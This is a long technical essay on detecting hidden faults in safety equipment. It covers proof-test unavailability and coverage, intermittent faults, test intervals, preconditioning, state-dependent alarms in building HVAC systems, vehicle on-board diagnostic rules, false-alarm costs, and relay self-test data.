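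A full test runs a function to completion, while a partial test stops short. The usual example is the shutdown valve in a chemical plant, which stays open for years and has to close in an emergency. Closing it fully often means stopping the plant, which is expensive, and shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe the alternative, a partial stroke test, which moves the valve through perhaps 15 or 20% of its travel. This usually shows whether the valve is stuck and barely disturbs the flow, but it can't show whether the valve seals when closed.

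Some tests require the process to be stopped. Others run during normal service, and some vehicle monitors run them automatically. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives further reasons why tests miss faults. Some tests would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Others would destroy the component, such as a powder canister that suppresses explosions. An owner could fire a few canisters from the same batch, which might reveal a design fault but would not reveal a defect in the installed canister.

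HSE also warns that some test methods are inadequate for duplicated equipment. If a pipe has two shutdown valves in a row and the tester closes both, the flow stops even if one valve is stuck, so the tester has to close them one at a time.

Finally, the tester chooses which states to test, starting with the list of operating states described earlier and paying extra attention to thresholds and timers. The A330's flight computers handled a single spike correctly, so a test with single spikes would have passed every time. A tester who knew about the 1.2-second holding period might have thought to add a second spike at the end of it.

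### Unavailability between tests

Suppose that faults arise in a component at a constant rate of λ per hour, that they don't show in normal operation, and that a test every τ hours finds and fixes any that are present. Immediately after a test, the chance that the component has a fault is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in an almost straight line from 0 to λτ, and its average over the interval is

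λτ/2

This average is the component's unavailability. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret it as either the average chance that the function is missing when something demands it or the average fraction of time that it is missing. If λ is one per million hours and the tests are yearly, so that τ is 8,760 hours, the unavailability is 0.0044, or about 38 hours a year. In most years the component loses no time, but when a test finds a fault, the fault has been there for six months on average.

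Most tests find no faults. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice that fault rate would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one found a fault. Technicians at a site with 25 such components should therefore find a fault roughly every two years. At that rate, the chance of finding none in ten years is only about 1%. If that happens, the components might be better than expected, but the owner should also consider whether the test can find the faults at all.

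The formula λτ/2 assumes a perfect test, one that reproduces the conditions of a real demand, reveals every hidden fault and introduces no new ones. It also assumes that repairs leave the component as good as new. Rausand and Lundteigen say these assumptions are unrealistic but sometimes close enough.

To allow for an imperfect test, let c be its coverage, here the share of the fault rate that the test can reveal. Faults of the kind the test can find arise at rate cλ and last until the next test. The others arise at rate (1 − c)λ and last until a real demand exposes them or the owner overhauls or replaces the component. If that happens only at the end of a service life of T hours, the average unavailability is

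cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

Suppose the same component is tested yearly with a coverage of 0.9 and has a service life of 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The first term is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0039, and the second is 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 175,200 / 2 = 0.0088. The total is 0.0127, almost three times the perfect-test result. The 10% of faults that the test misses account for 69% of this total.

| Test programme | Faults the test can find | Faults it misses | Total unavailability |
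|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, coverage 0.9 | 0.0039 | 0.0088 | 0.0127 |
| Twice a year, coverage 0.9 | 0.0020 | 0.0088 | 0.0107 |
| Yearly, coverage 0.95 | 0.0042 | 0.0044 | 0.0085 |
| Yearly, coverage 0.9, full overhaul after 10 years | 0.0039 | 0.0044 | 0.0083 |

Testing twice as often lowers the total by only about 16%. Even testing every minute would leave it at 0.0088, because repeating the test does not reduce the second term. Raising the coverage from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers the total by a third without adding test dates. If the test misses the remaining tenth of faults because they appear only in states it never enters, adding one of those states can lower the total more than any increase in frequency.

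Unavailability also rises steadily, which the average does not show. It averages 0.0044 in the first year and 0.021 in the twentieth, nearly five times as much, even though the component has passed the same test every year.

There is even more reason to add states when testing for design faults, which are present from the first day rather than arising at a rate λ. A test that never enters the state that triggers such a fault will miss it no matter how often the test is repeated. A single test in that state on one unit can reveal the fault for the whole fleet.

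### Estimating the coverage

The result depends heavily on c, which is hard to know. To estimate it, Rausand and Lundteigen multiply each failure mode's share of all dangerous hidden faults by the chance that the test would reveal it, then add up the products. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a shutdown valve's dangerous hidden faults make it stick and 30% make it leak when closed. If a partial stroke test finds 95% of the sticking faults and none of the leaks, its coverage c is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%.

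The shares usually come from handbooks of past failures, and the chances from expert judgement. The handbooks omit any state-dependent fault whose triggering state has never occurred, because it has produced no failures to record. Such a fault gets no weight, so the coverage looks higher than it is.

An error in the coverage estimate can be serious when an owner uses partial tests to justify fewer full ones. Rausand and Lundteigen give an example with a fault rate of, again, one per million hours, a partial stroke test every two months with 80% coverage, and a full test every year. If the full test is perfect, the unavailability is 0.0015, compared with 0.0044 for yearly full tests alone. The owner could instead accept an unavailability of 0.0044 and run the full test only about every 4.3 years. If the partial test's coverage were really 60%, this schedule would give an unavailability of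 0.0080, almost twice what the owner had accepted.

### Faults that come and go

So far, a fault that arises has stayed until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connection, may be absent at the moment of the test. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, models a unit that alternates at random between healthy and faulty spells. Let λ now be the rate at which the fault appears in a healthy unit and θ the rate at which it disappears again, so that healthy spells last 1/λ hours on average and faulty spells 1/θ. A test always finds the fault if it is present at that moment. If the last test found nothing, the chance that the next one, τ hours later, finds the fault is

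P = λ/(λ + θ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + θ)τ))

The first factor is the share of time the fault is present. The second is close to 1 when the tests are far apart and falls as they get closer together, because a unit that was healthy a few minutes ago is probably still healthy. Finding the fault takes 1/P tests on average, or τ/P hours.

The chapter's worked example has healthy spells of 24 hours and faulty spells of 2.4 hours, so the fault is present one eleventh of the time. The formula then gives these results:

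| Time between tests | Chance that a test finds the fault | Average number of tests | Average time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3% | 30 | 30 hours |
| 6 hours | 8.5% | 12 | 3 days |
| 1 day | 9.1% | 11 | 11 days |
| 1 year | 9.1% | 11 | 11 years |

A yearly test, which would find a permanent fault within a year, takes 11 years on average to find this one. Hourly tests find it much sooner but need almost three times as many tests. The cheapest interval depends on k, the cost of one test divided by the cost of running the unit for an hour, and it is the value of τ that satisfies

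(e^((λ + θ)τ) − 1)/(λ + θ) − τ = k

If one test costs as much as 24 hours of running, the best interval in this example is about 6 hours.

If the first faulty spell could cause an accident, tests need to catch it while it lasts. For an 80% chance of doing so, they have to be less than half an average faulty spell apart. *Inspection Policies* gives values between 0.43 and 0.46 of an average spell, almost regardless of how rare the spells are. For the unit above, that means a test every 66 minutes. For faulty spells averaging 0.4 seconds, it would mean a check roughly every fifth of a second, which only an automatic monitor can do.

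The model assumes that the fault comes and goes independently of the test, but real intermittent faults often have a trigger, such as heat, vibration or damp. If the trigger is missing on the workbench, the technician will not find the fault, however many tests they run. This may be why technicians found nothing wrong with the Flight 72 data unit when they tested it in 2006, although nobody has identified the trigger. Heating or shaking a unit during the test could therefore be more useful than repeating the test under the same workbench conditions.

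### Choosing an interval when testing has a price

The formula λτ/2 suggests testing as often as the budget allows. But many tests take the function out of service while they run, and a demand could arrive during the test. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the NRC, add a term for this. If each test takes d hours, the unavailability is approximately

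λτ/2 + d/τ

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − d/τ², to zero gives the best interval:

τ = √(2d/λ)

For a fault rate of one per million hours and a four-hour test, the best interval is 2,828 hours, or about four months. If the crew can usually stop the test and restore the function in time, d is the test length multiplied by the share of attempts that fail. With one failure in ten attempts, d becomes 0.4 hours and the best interval drops to 894 hours.

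An engineer can test at roughly the best interval and lose little. An interval 36% too short or 56% too long raises the unavailability by only 10%. This tolerance is useful because fault rates are rarely known precisely. In an example from Lofgren and colleagues, the best estimate of λ leads to an interval of 1,633 hours. If the true rate is more than three times as high, keeping that interval makes the unavailability less than 20% higher than it would be at the best interval for the true rate.

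Coverage usually matters more than the test interval. With a coverage of 0.9 and a 20-year life, running the four-hour test at its best interval instead of yearly lowers the total unavailability from 0.0132 to 0.0114. Raising the coverage to 0.95 while keeping the yearly test lowers it to 0.0090. Even if testing the additional states takes the function out of service for another hour each year, that adds only 0.0001.

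When a system tests itself, scheduled tests need to find only the faults that the self-tests miss, so they can be less frequent. In *Predicting the Optimum Routine Test Interval for Protective Relays* (1995), Kumm, Weber and colleagues calculated that technicians should test a relay without self-tests about once a month, but that a relay whose self-tests catch 99% of faults is in service more of the time if they test it less often.

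Tests can also add to the risk they are meant to reduce. In *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues examined the valves that close the main steam lines of boiling water reactors. They estimated that each quarterly test had a 6.7% chance of upsetting the plant badly enough to cause or require an emergency shutdown. Such shutdowns put demands on other safety systems, which slightly raises the risk of damaging the reactor core. The study compared this risk with the risk from valve faults that tests detect. Testing less often lowers the first risk but raises the second, because faults have longer to accumulate.

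The two risks are equal at an interval of 54 days, and Kim and colleagues conclude that testing more often than that does more harm than good. At least one plant was testing every two weeks. If the figures scale as the model assumes, its combined risk was about twice what it would have been at 54 days. Kim and colleagues also consider lengthening the quarterly interval to 150 days and call the increase in risk marginal. The increase is small in absolute terms, from 7.0 to 9.6 in ten million per reactor-year, but it is a 38% rise. They advise against lengthening an interval too much, for example by more than doubling it, because people who seldom perform a test are more likely to make mistakes in it.

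Testing also causes slower harm through wear. Emergency diesel generators, for example, undergo stress every time they start. In the model Kim and colleagues use, each test adds a fixed amount to the chance that the equipment fails on demand. If each test added 1% of the original chance, ten years of monthly tests would raise the chance of failure to 2.2 times its original value, and quarterly tests would raise it to 1.4 times.

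When a function has two redundant channels, the timing of the tests also matters. If technicians test both channels on the same day, the chance that both have a fault t hours later is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3. Testing the second channel halfway between tests of the first lowers the average to 5(λτ)²/24, a reduction of 37.5% with the same number of tests. Lundteigen and Rausand call this staggered testing and note that it makes the channels less dependent on each other. It probably also makes a technician less likely to repeat a mistake on both channels.

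### How a passed test can mislead

Tests often take place in milder conditions than the real demand. The damper's linkage may bind only in damp air, and the engineer may test it on a dry day. A shutdown valve that closes easily in an empty pipe may stick against full pressure. Electronics can have the same problem. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of transistor ageing that slows a chip while voltage is applied and partly reverses when the voltage is off. (Researchers disagree about whether the recovery can be complete.) A circuit board that spent the night on a shelf before its test may therefore perform better than it did in service.

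Maintenance just before a test can have a similar effect, which nuclear engineers call preconditioning. If a technician greases a valve's stem and moves the valve once before the official test, the test measures the second movement. In an emergency, the valve would have had to make the first movement after months of standing still. *Maintenance*, a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, gives guidance on when such preparation is acceptable. An NRC archive entry (2020) records a violation found in the summer of 1996, in which the written test procedure itself included steps that preconditioned the component. A simple safeguard is to record the first movement before anyone cleans, adjusts or exercises the equipment.

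The result also describes the system during the test, and technicians sometimes leave it in a different condition. The engineer who set the outdoor temperature to 12 °C in January may forget to remove the override. The damper then stays wide open on freezing days, which the occupants will soon notice. They would not notice a trip circuit that was left disconnected. If each test has probability e of leaving a hidden fault that lasts until the next test, the average unavailability rises by e, because the function is missing for that whole interval. One such mistake in 200 tests adds 0.005, more than the 0.0039 from all the random faults that the yearly test in the earlier example can find.

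A longer interval between tests doesn't help, because each mistake then lasts longer. The engineer can save a copy of the settings before the test and compare it with the settings afterwards. The comparison will catch a forgotten override but not a loose wire, so a final check of the function should come after everything is reconnected.

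## Setting real-time alarms

If building A's damper jams in November, a test every October would find the jam 11 months later, and a review every May would find it about a month after it first wasted energy. A program that compares the building's readings every few minutes could report the jam on the first mild morning. A real-time alarm is already running when the system enters a rare state, so nobody has to predict when that will happen or make it happen. However, a check that runs thousands of times a day on healthy equipment will sometimes raise false alarms, and people who receive too many of them stop reading the alarms.

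### Building an alarm

An alarm needs a prediction of what a healthy system would do in the same state. The prediction can come from physics, from past readings or from a similar unit. For the damper, simple physics is enough. The ventilation plant mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, so the mixture's temperature depends on the proportions. With 20% outdoor air at 12 °C and 80% room air at 22 °C, the mixture should be at 20 °C. With the damper fully open, the mixture contains no room air and should be at 12 °C.

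The program calculates the residual by subtracting the prediction from the measurement. When the controller has commanded the damper fully open, the residual is near zero if the damper is working and 8 °C if it is jammed at its 20% minimum.

Residuals are rarely zero even when the system is healthy, because sensors have errors and air mixes unevenly. The engineer therefore sets a threshold and ignores anything below it. Schein, Bushby and colleagues (2003), in *Results from Field Testing*, suggest setting the threshold by adding the uncertainties of the sensors involved, but in their own trials for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they chose thresholds by judgement at each site.

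One threshold seldom suits every operating state. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C in the hour after the plant starts each morning and 0.4 °C for the rest of the day. A threshold of three standard deviations would be 4.5 °C in the first hour and 1.2 °C afterwards. If the engineer used 4.5 °C all day, the alarm would miss a damper stuck at 65% outdoor air, which produces a residual of only 3.5 °C on the same mild day.

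Thresholds are harder to set for rare states because there are so few healthy readings. With six independent readings, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. A program that predicts from past readings will also treat a jam as normal if the damper had already jammed when the engineer collected them. The mixing calculation helps here because it is based on physics and is as valid on the first mild day as on the hundredth. Such a calculation is rarely available for monitoring robot policies.

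Many alarms also require persistence, meaning the residual must stay above the threshold for several checks in a row. If noise alone exceeds the threshold on 1 check in 1,000, and the checks are independent, it exceeds it twice in a row about once in a million. Readings taken minutes apart usually share the same weather and sensor errors, so the real improvement is smaller. Persistence also makes the alarm miss short failures, as the A330's one-second rule missed the shorter spikes on Qantas Flight 72.

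Finally, the engineer decides who or what responds. The jammed damper wastes about $1,050 a year, so listing it in a weekly report is enough. A relay has to open a breaker within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for a person to decide. But when the response is automatic, a false alarm causes a failure, as when a broken relay disconnects a healthy line.

### Rules for one state at a time

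NIST's rules for air-handling units, the machines that mix, heat and cool a building's air, show how an alarm can adapt to the operating state. The program infers the mode from the commands that the controller sends to the heating valve, the cooling valve and the outside-air damper:

| Mode | Heating valve | Cooling valve | Outside-air damper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heating | Open | Closed | Minimum |
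| 2. Cooling with outdoor air | Closed | Closed | Partly or fully open |
| 3. Refrigeration with all outdoor air | Closed | Open | Fully open |
| 4. Refrigeration with minimum outdoor air | Closed | Open | Minimum |
| 5. Unknown | Any other combination | | |

The program then applies only the rules for that mode and the four that apply in every mode. Each of the program's 28 rules describes a relationship that should not occur in a healthy unit.

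Rule 10 applies only in mode 3, when the damper should be fully open and the mixed air should therefore be the same temperature as the outdoor air. The rule raises an alarm if the two temperatures differ by more than the threshold. In winter the same comparison would raise an alarm all day, because most of the mixed air is supposed to come from the rooms.

Rule 7 applies only in mode 2, when the heating and cooling valves should both be closed. The air leaving the unit should then be at the mixed-air temperature plus the heat added by the fan, about 1.1 °C by default. A larger difference suggests a leaking valve or a bad sensor. In the mechanical cooling modes, a leaking heating valve is hard to detect because the cooling valve opens further to compensate. In heating mode, the open heating valve would trigger Rule 7 on every cold day.

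On building A's first mild morning, the controller commands the damper to open, but the blades don't move, so the air stays too warm. The controller raises the command to 100% and then opens the cooling valve. Those commands match mode 3, so the program starts running Rule 10 even though the blades are still at their minimum. With a threshold of 1.7 °C and the room temperature given above, the rule detects the jam whenever the outdoor air is below about 19.9 °C. In modes 1 and 4, the program would compare the share of outdoor air with the required minimum, and the jammed damper would pass the check.

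Nine of the 28 rules, including rules 7 and 10, need a mixed-air temperature sensor. At a restaurant in the NIST trials, the monitoring firm did not record mixed-air temperature, so Schein and colleagues had to leave these rules out.

The rules detected short-lived problems. In a federal office building in California, one unit's heating valve was open for 25 minutes while its damper was fully open to cool the building. That combination fits no normal mode, and one of the rules for mode 5 identified it as simultaneous heating and cooling. Staff traced the fault to an error in the control sequence and corrected it, and the fault did not recur. An hourly log would have had about a 40% chance of including a reading from those 25 minutes.

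On another day, Rule 10 flagged the same unit because its mixed air read about 3 °C warmer than the outdoor air for some eight hours. The damper was working, but the outdoor sensor was on the roof, some way from the air intake, and the staff couldn't move it. If the engineer leaves the threshold at 1.7 °C, the alarm will probably go off on most mild days. Raising the threshold above 3 °C would hide partly stuck dampers. Adding the usual 3 °C offset to the prediction is better if the offset is steady, but sun on the roof could easily change it.

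These trials show that the rules can find real faults, several of which the building staff confirmed. The trials don't establish how often the rules miss faults or raise false alarms, because Schein and colleagues reported selected examples of faulty operation and did not count either kind of error.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on single readings is good at catching a residual of 8 °C but not a small one. If a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation and the threshold is three standard deviations, each reading has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, so detection takes 44 readings on average.

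The cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up the evidence from successive readings. Let x be the residual minus its healthy average, divided by its healthy standard deviation. At each reading the program updates a running sum S:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the max stops the sum from falling below zero. (A mirror-image sum catches shifts in the other direction.)

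In a healthy system x averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k from each reading tends to bring the sum back towards zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a fault that shifts x by one standard deviation makes the sum grow by about 0.5 per reading, so it reaches h after about 10 readings.

Now suppose the fault shows only in a rare state, and each visit to that state lasts 6 readings. The sum typically reaches about 3 by the end of a visit. If the program resets the sum to zero between visits, the alarm catches the fault on only roughly one visit in four, when noise pushes the sum past 5. If the program carries the sum over instead, the sum typically reaches 5 on the fourth reading of the second visit.

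The program has to freeze the sum S while the system is in other states. If it kept updating S with healthy readings, the allowance would reduce S from 3 to zero after about six of them. The simplest solution is to keep a separate sum for each operating state and update it only while the system is in that state. Technicians should reset the sum after a repair or a sensor calibration, since the old evidence no longer applies.

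NIST's own program for the boxes that regulate airflow to each area of a building is much less sensitive. It uses k = 3 and h = 900 with one reading a minute, and it holds the sums at zero while the building is unoccupied and for the first hour after people return. A residual of five standard deviations has to last 7.5 hours to raise an alarm. A failure that appears for only three hours a day would need a residual averaging eight standard deviations, because the sums don't carry over from one day to the next.

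The high limit makes sense given the number of false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a healthy signal with independent, normally distributed noise raises a false alarm about once every 930 readings. A building with 1,000 such signals, each read every 15 minutes, would have about 100 false alarms a day.

Schein and colleagues ran the less sensitive version on nine boxes at a community college for 20 weeks. Two boxes with persistent problems produced 81% of the alarms, and two others produced one alarm each. Four of the boxes often went off together, which suggested a problem in the air-handling unit that supplied them. Around the Memorial Day holiday, the supply air stayed above 23.9 °C for nearly 20 hours. The likely cause was a scheduling error that left the ventilation running as if the building were occupied while the refrigeration plant was off. Holiday schedules are a rare operating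 state, and this failure lasted long enough for even the less sensitive version to detect it.

### Enable conditions and how often a monitor runs

An alarm may be silent because it was not running. One of the boxes at the college had only 13 alarms in 20 weeks, partly because it spent most of that time in heating mode, when the program checked only its airflow and not the room temperature. Conditions that must hold before a monitor runs are called enable conditions. They prevent false alarms in states where the prediction is unreliable, but the monitor also can't detect faults in those states.

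California has regulated these gaps in cars more closely than most industries do. The California Air Resources Board's *Malfunction and Diagnostic System Requirements* (2015) requires each car's computer to monitor the car's emission controls for the actual life of the vehicle. US federal rules for cars from model year 2027 draw on the California requirements, according to the text published by the compliance company J. J. Keller.

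The catalyst that cleans a petrol engine's exhaust works poorly until it is hot, so many engines deliberately burn fuel inefficiently for the first seconds after a cold start to heat it. A fault in this function has no effect once the engine is warm. CARB's *Final Regulation Order* (2022) phases in a monitor for such faults from model year 2026. The monitor starts with the engine and runs for at most 30 seconds while the car idles. It has to report a malfunction if the engine delivers less than 20% of the extra heating effort that the cold-start program specifies. The monitor doesn't have to run if the driver idles for less than 10 of those 30 seconds.

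A manufacturer could prevent nearly all alarms from any monitor by choosing enable conditions that almost never occur. California guards against this with the in-use performance ratio. *US: On Board Diagnostics*, a page on TransportPolicy.net, defines it as the number of monitoring events divided by the number of driving events, both of which the car counts. Heavy-duty engines from 2013 onward must have a ratio of at least 0.100, which means that the monitor runs on at least one trip in 10.

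The 2022 order sets the following minimums for monitors that check how well the exhaust filter in a diesel passenger car traps soot. Monitors that use a separate method of counting trips are exempt. The last two columns assume that a monitor has the same chance of running on each counted trip, regardless of what happened on other trips.

| Model years | Minimum ratio | Trips for a 95% chance of at least one run | Average trips for two runs |
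|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 0.100 | 29 | 20 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.150 | 19 | 13 |
| 2026–2028, soot threshold 17.5 mg per mile | 0.336 | 8 | 6 |
| 2026–2028, soot threshold 10 mg per mile | 0.150 | 19 | 13 |

For 2026 to 2028, manufacturers can choose between a monitor that must detect smaller soot leaks and one that runs more than twice as often. The more sensitive monitor probably needs steadier driving conditions, so it has fewer opportunities to run. According to CARB's *OBD II Regulations and Rulemaking*, the amendments allowing this choice took effect on 30 November 2022, and the board scheduled a hearing on further amendments for November 2025.

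The average for two runs matters because cars usually don't light the warning lamp at the first detection. The regulation, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, calls the record of a first detection a pending fault code. If the lamp needs a second detection, a monitor with a ratio of 0.150 takes about 13 trips on average to light it, even if every run detects the fault.

The ratio measures how often a monitor runs, but the monitor may run in states where the fault can't appear. A monitor that runs only at steady motorway speed in mild weather could run on every second trip and still never detect a fault that appears only in severe cold. To find such gaps, an engineer would have to calculate a separate ratio for each operating state listed earlier.

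The state also matters when determining whether a fault has gone away. For misfires and fuel-system faults, California's regulation defines "similar conditions" as an engine speed within 375 revolutions per minute of the speed when the fault occurred, a load within 20%, and the same warm-up status. A monitor that waits for similar conditions won't clear a fault found in a cold engine under heavy load just because the engine later idled normally when warm.

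### What false alarms cost

Suppose a program checks 1,000 points (sensor readings or commands) in a building every 15 minutes, and each check on healthy equipment has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. The program makes 96,000 checks a day and raises 96 false alarms on average. If a technician spends 10 minutes looking into each one, that takes 16 hours a day.

Lin, Kramer and Granderson (2020), in *Building fault detection and diagnostics*, report that among 27 users of such programs, the median costs per building were $12,500 for installation, $4,000 a year for software and $15,000 a year for staff time. At the study's rate of $125 an hour, the staff budget pays for 120 hours a year. At 10 minutes per alarm, that is enough to look into only about two alarms a day, even if the staff did nothing else. The median installation had about 1,300 points, which would produce 125 false alarms a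 day at the rates above.

How many alarms are worth looking into depends on how common the fault is. Let f be the share of checks made while a failure is showing, d the chance that such a check raises an alarm, and a the false alarm rate. True alarms then make up fd of all checks and false alarms (1 − f)a, so the share of alarms that are true is

fd / (fd + (1 − f)a)

Suppose 5 of 1,000 dampers in building A's climate have jammed at the minimum. The jam shows only in mild weather, for 175 hours a year, or 700 checks per damper. If d is 0.9, the 5 jammed dampers produce 3,150 true alarms a year. If the program checks every damper around the clock with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it also produces about 35,000 false alarms, and only 8% of alarms are true. If it checks only in mild weather, it produces the same true alarms but only about 700 false ones, so 82% of alarms are true.

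| Share of dampers jammed | True alarms, checking at all hours | True alarms, checking only in mild weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 8% | 82% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.09% | 4% |

Enable conditions therefore reduce false alarms most when they match the state in which the fault shows, but they aren't enough for the rarest faults. With 1 damper in 20,000 jammed, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000 before 82% of alarms were true again. Requiring the alarm condition to persist or using a cumulative sum can lower this rate, but these methods miss shorter visits to the state in which the fault shows.

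The 3,150 true alarms come from only five faults, so the program should group repeated alarms from the same damper into one. It should also group simultaneous alarms from several devices, such as the four boxes that went off together at the college.

### Three building algorithms on the same 75 days

Lin and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also tested three alarm programs on the same data. Two were commercial products and the third was a version of NIST's rules for air-handling units. The data covered 75 separate days of one-minute readings from test facilities and simulations. On 47 days the unit had a known fault, such as a stuck damper, a leaking valve or a biased temperature sensor, and on 28 it had no fault. The vendors received a description of the equipment and its control sequences but not the list of faulty days. They ran their programs with default thresholds.

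| Result | Range across the three programs |
|---|---|
| Faulty days with an alarm | 70–94% |
| Healthy days with an alarm | 36–86% |
| Faulty days with the correct cause named | 51–66% |

The program that caught the most faults also raised the most false alarms. It went off on 94% of faulty days and 86% of healthy days, so its alarms were almost no help in telling the two apart. About 65% of the days when it went off had a fault, compared with 63% of all days in the trial. If only 1 day in 100 had a fault, about 1.1% of the days when it went off would have one. For the program with the lowest false alarm rate, the figure would be at most 2.6%.

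A daily false alarm rate is a stricter measure than a rate per check. A program that makes 1,000 independent checks a day, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, gives a false alarm on 63% of healthy days. The vendors might also have done better if they had adjusted their thresholds to the equipment, as they could for a paying customer. With only 28 healthy days, one day changes the false alarm rate by 3.6 percentage points. Lin and colleagues warn that the dataset is too small for conclusions about how well such programs work in general.

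The figures for naming the cause come from lenient scoring, in which an answer counted as correct if the true cause appeared anywhere in the program's list. On one day with a leaking heating valve, a commercial program listed 12 possible causes under three headings, which would have left a technician with most of the diagnosis still to do.

The trial also counted a stuck damper as a fault on every day it was stuck, whether or not the weather would have revealed it. If a damper was stuck at its minimum on a day that called for the minimum, a program that raised no alarm would have been marked wrong, although the temperatures contained no evidence of the fault. Some of the misses may be of this kind. A test of alarms for state-dependent faults should report results separately for days when the fault could show in the data.

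### When the alarm itself fails

An alarm program can also have hidden faults, and if it stops, operators may mistake the lack of alarms for a healthy system. This happened for well over an hour in the control room at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose software fault helped cause the blackout of August 2003. According to the US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, the alarm program stopped soon after 2:14 p.m. Unprocessed events piled up, and the main server failed about half an hour later, followed by its backup.

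The first of the three high-voltage lines tripped at 3:05 p.m. The operators recognised that something was wrong with the alarm program at about 3:42, after all three lines had tripped. A warning within ten minutes of the alarms stopping would have given them about 40 minutes to start checking the grid by other means before the first line tripped.

A simple way to detect a dead alarm is to send it an artificial event at regular intervals and check that the alarm appears. A separate device should do the checking and call someone if it doesn't. Checking that the computer is on isn't enough, because FirstEnergy's main server kept running for almost half an hour after the alarm program had stopped. The artificial event should take the same route as a real one, from the incoming data to the operator's screen. With one event a minute, a failure would go unnoticed for about 30 seconds on average.

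Silence can be informative if alarms are normally frequent. A program that raises 96 alarms a day at random times has only about a 2% chance of raising none for an hour, so a quiet hour is a good reason to call. This doesn't work for an alarm that goes off once a year.

The artificial event shows that the alarm program is running, but not that its thresholds are right. To check those, someone has to introduce a fault and see whether the alarm detects it. California requires car manufacturers to do this. According to the regulation's text on Justia, they set one component at a time to the limit at which the monitor should react, then run the car or engine through a standard driving cycle. To test for fuel-vapour leaks, they make a 0.02-inch (0.5 mm) hole near the fuel filler and, in a separate test, near the canister that stores the vapour. For some diesel catalysts, they also remove all the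 contents and check that the monitor detects this. They can simulate a worn component electronically if they show that the results match those of a real one.

Such tests of the alarm are scheduled, so they have the same weakness as other scheduled tests. A monitor that detects a leak on the standard cycle may miss it at −20 °C, and testing faults one at a time leaves combinations untested. For the damper alarm, an engineer could hold the blades at their minimum on a mild day and wait for Rule 10 to go off. In January she could feed the program a recording of the jam from the previous April, which would test the rule and its threshold but not the sensors.

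## Choosing between the three methods and combining them

An owner has to divide a limited budget among alarms, tests and record reviews, but few field studies compare these methods directly. The two most useful studies are a relay manufacturer's count of the failures that self-tests detected, and a trial in which engineers and a fault-detection program searched the same two buildings.

### What self-tests catch in relays

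*Test the Right Stuff* (Genz, Haas and Zimmerman, 2022) analyses more than 3,300 failed relays that customers returned to Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, the manufacturer that employs all three authors. Self-tests had detected the failure in 75.1% of the relays. The table shows where the other failures were and what could have detected them.

| Where the failure was | Share of all failures | What can find it |
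|---|---|---|
| Parts that self-tests cover, such as the processor, memory and power supply | 75.1% | Self-test alarm |
| Display and front panel | 8.9% | Looking at the relay |
| Input and output contacts | 5.9% | Scheduled test |
| Current and voltage inputs | 4.6% | Continuous comparison with another relay's readings |
| Communications | 4.1% | Continuous monitoring of the channel |
| Other, such as broken cables and connectors | 1.4% | Scheduled test |

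Self-tests caught 75.1% of the relay failures. Continuous monitoring of the inputs and communications would raise that to 83.8%, and looking at the display would raise it to 92.7%, leaving 7.3% for scheduled tests. But a relay with a dead display still protects its line. Excluding display failures, self-tests caught 82% of failures, continuous monitoring could have caught nearly 10%, and 8% needed a scheduled test.

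The true share for self-tests is probably a little lower, because relays with unnoticed failures are still in service and so can't be among the returned units.

### Why a quiet line hides failures for longer

Genz and colleagues also used a Markov model to estimate how much of the time a relay cannot protect its line. In the model, the relay moves between ten states at constant average rates, which determine the share of time it spends in each. The states include normal service, waiting for repair, being out of service for a test, and several kinds of undetected failure. The relay fails once in 500 years on average, a repair takes a day and a test takes four hours.

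An undetected failure lasts until a scheduled test finds it or a short circuit exposes it. If tests come every T years on average and the line has c short circuits a year, the average duration in years is

1/(1/T + c)

About 16% of failures disable the protection without triggering a self-test alarm, or 0.00032 such failures per relay per year. Multiplying this rate by their average duration gives most of the unavailability. The totals below are the published totals for tests every 12 years, and the breakdown is derived from the model's parameters.

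| Unavailability, in parts per 10,000 | Two short circuits a year | One short circuit every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected failures | 1.54 (each lasts 0.48 years) | 5.49 (each lasts 1.71 years) |
| Time out of service for tests | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Repairs and rounding | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Total | 2.05 | 5.94 |

The quieter line is therefore unprotected for about 5.2 hours a year, compared with 1.8 hours for the busier one. Both lines have the same type of relay and the same test schedule, but relay failures stay hidden longer on the quieter line because it has fewer short circuits to expose them.

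Frequent short circuits aren't an advantage, because a short circuit that exposes a failed relay often results in a wrong trip or a failure to trip. In the model, short circuits expose 96% of undetected failures on the busier line before a test can find them, and 86% on the quieter one. The quieter line also needs its relay less often. Multiplying each relay's unavailability by the number of short circuits on its line gives about 4.1 missed short circuits per 10,000 relay-years on the busier line and 3.0 on the quieter one.

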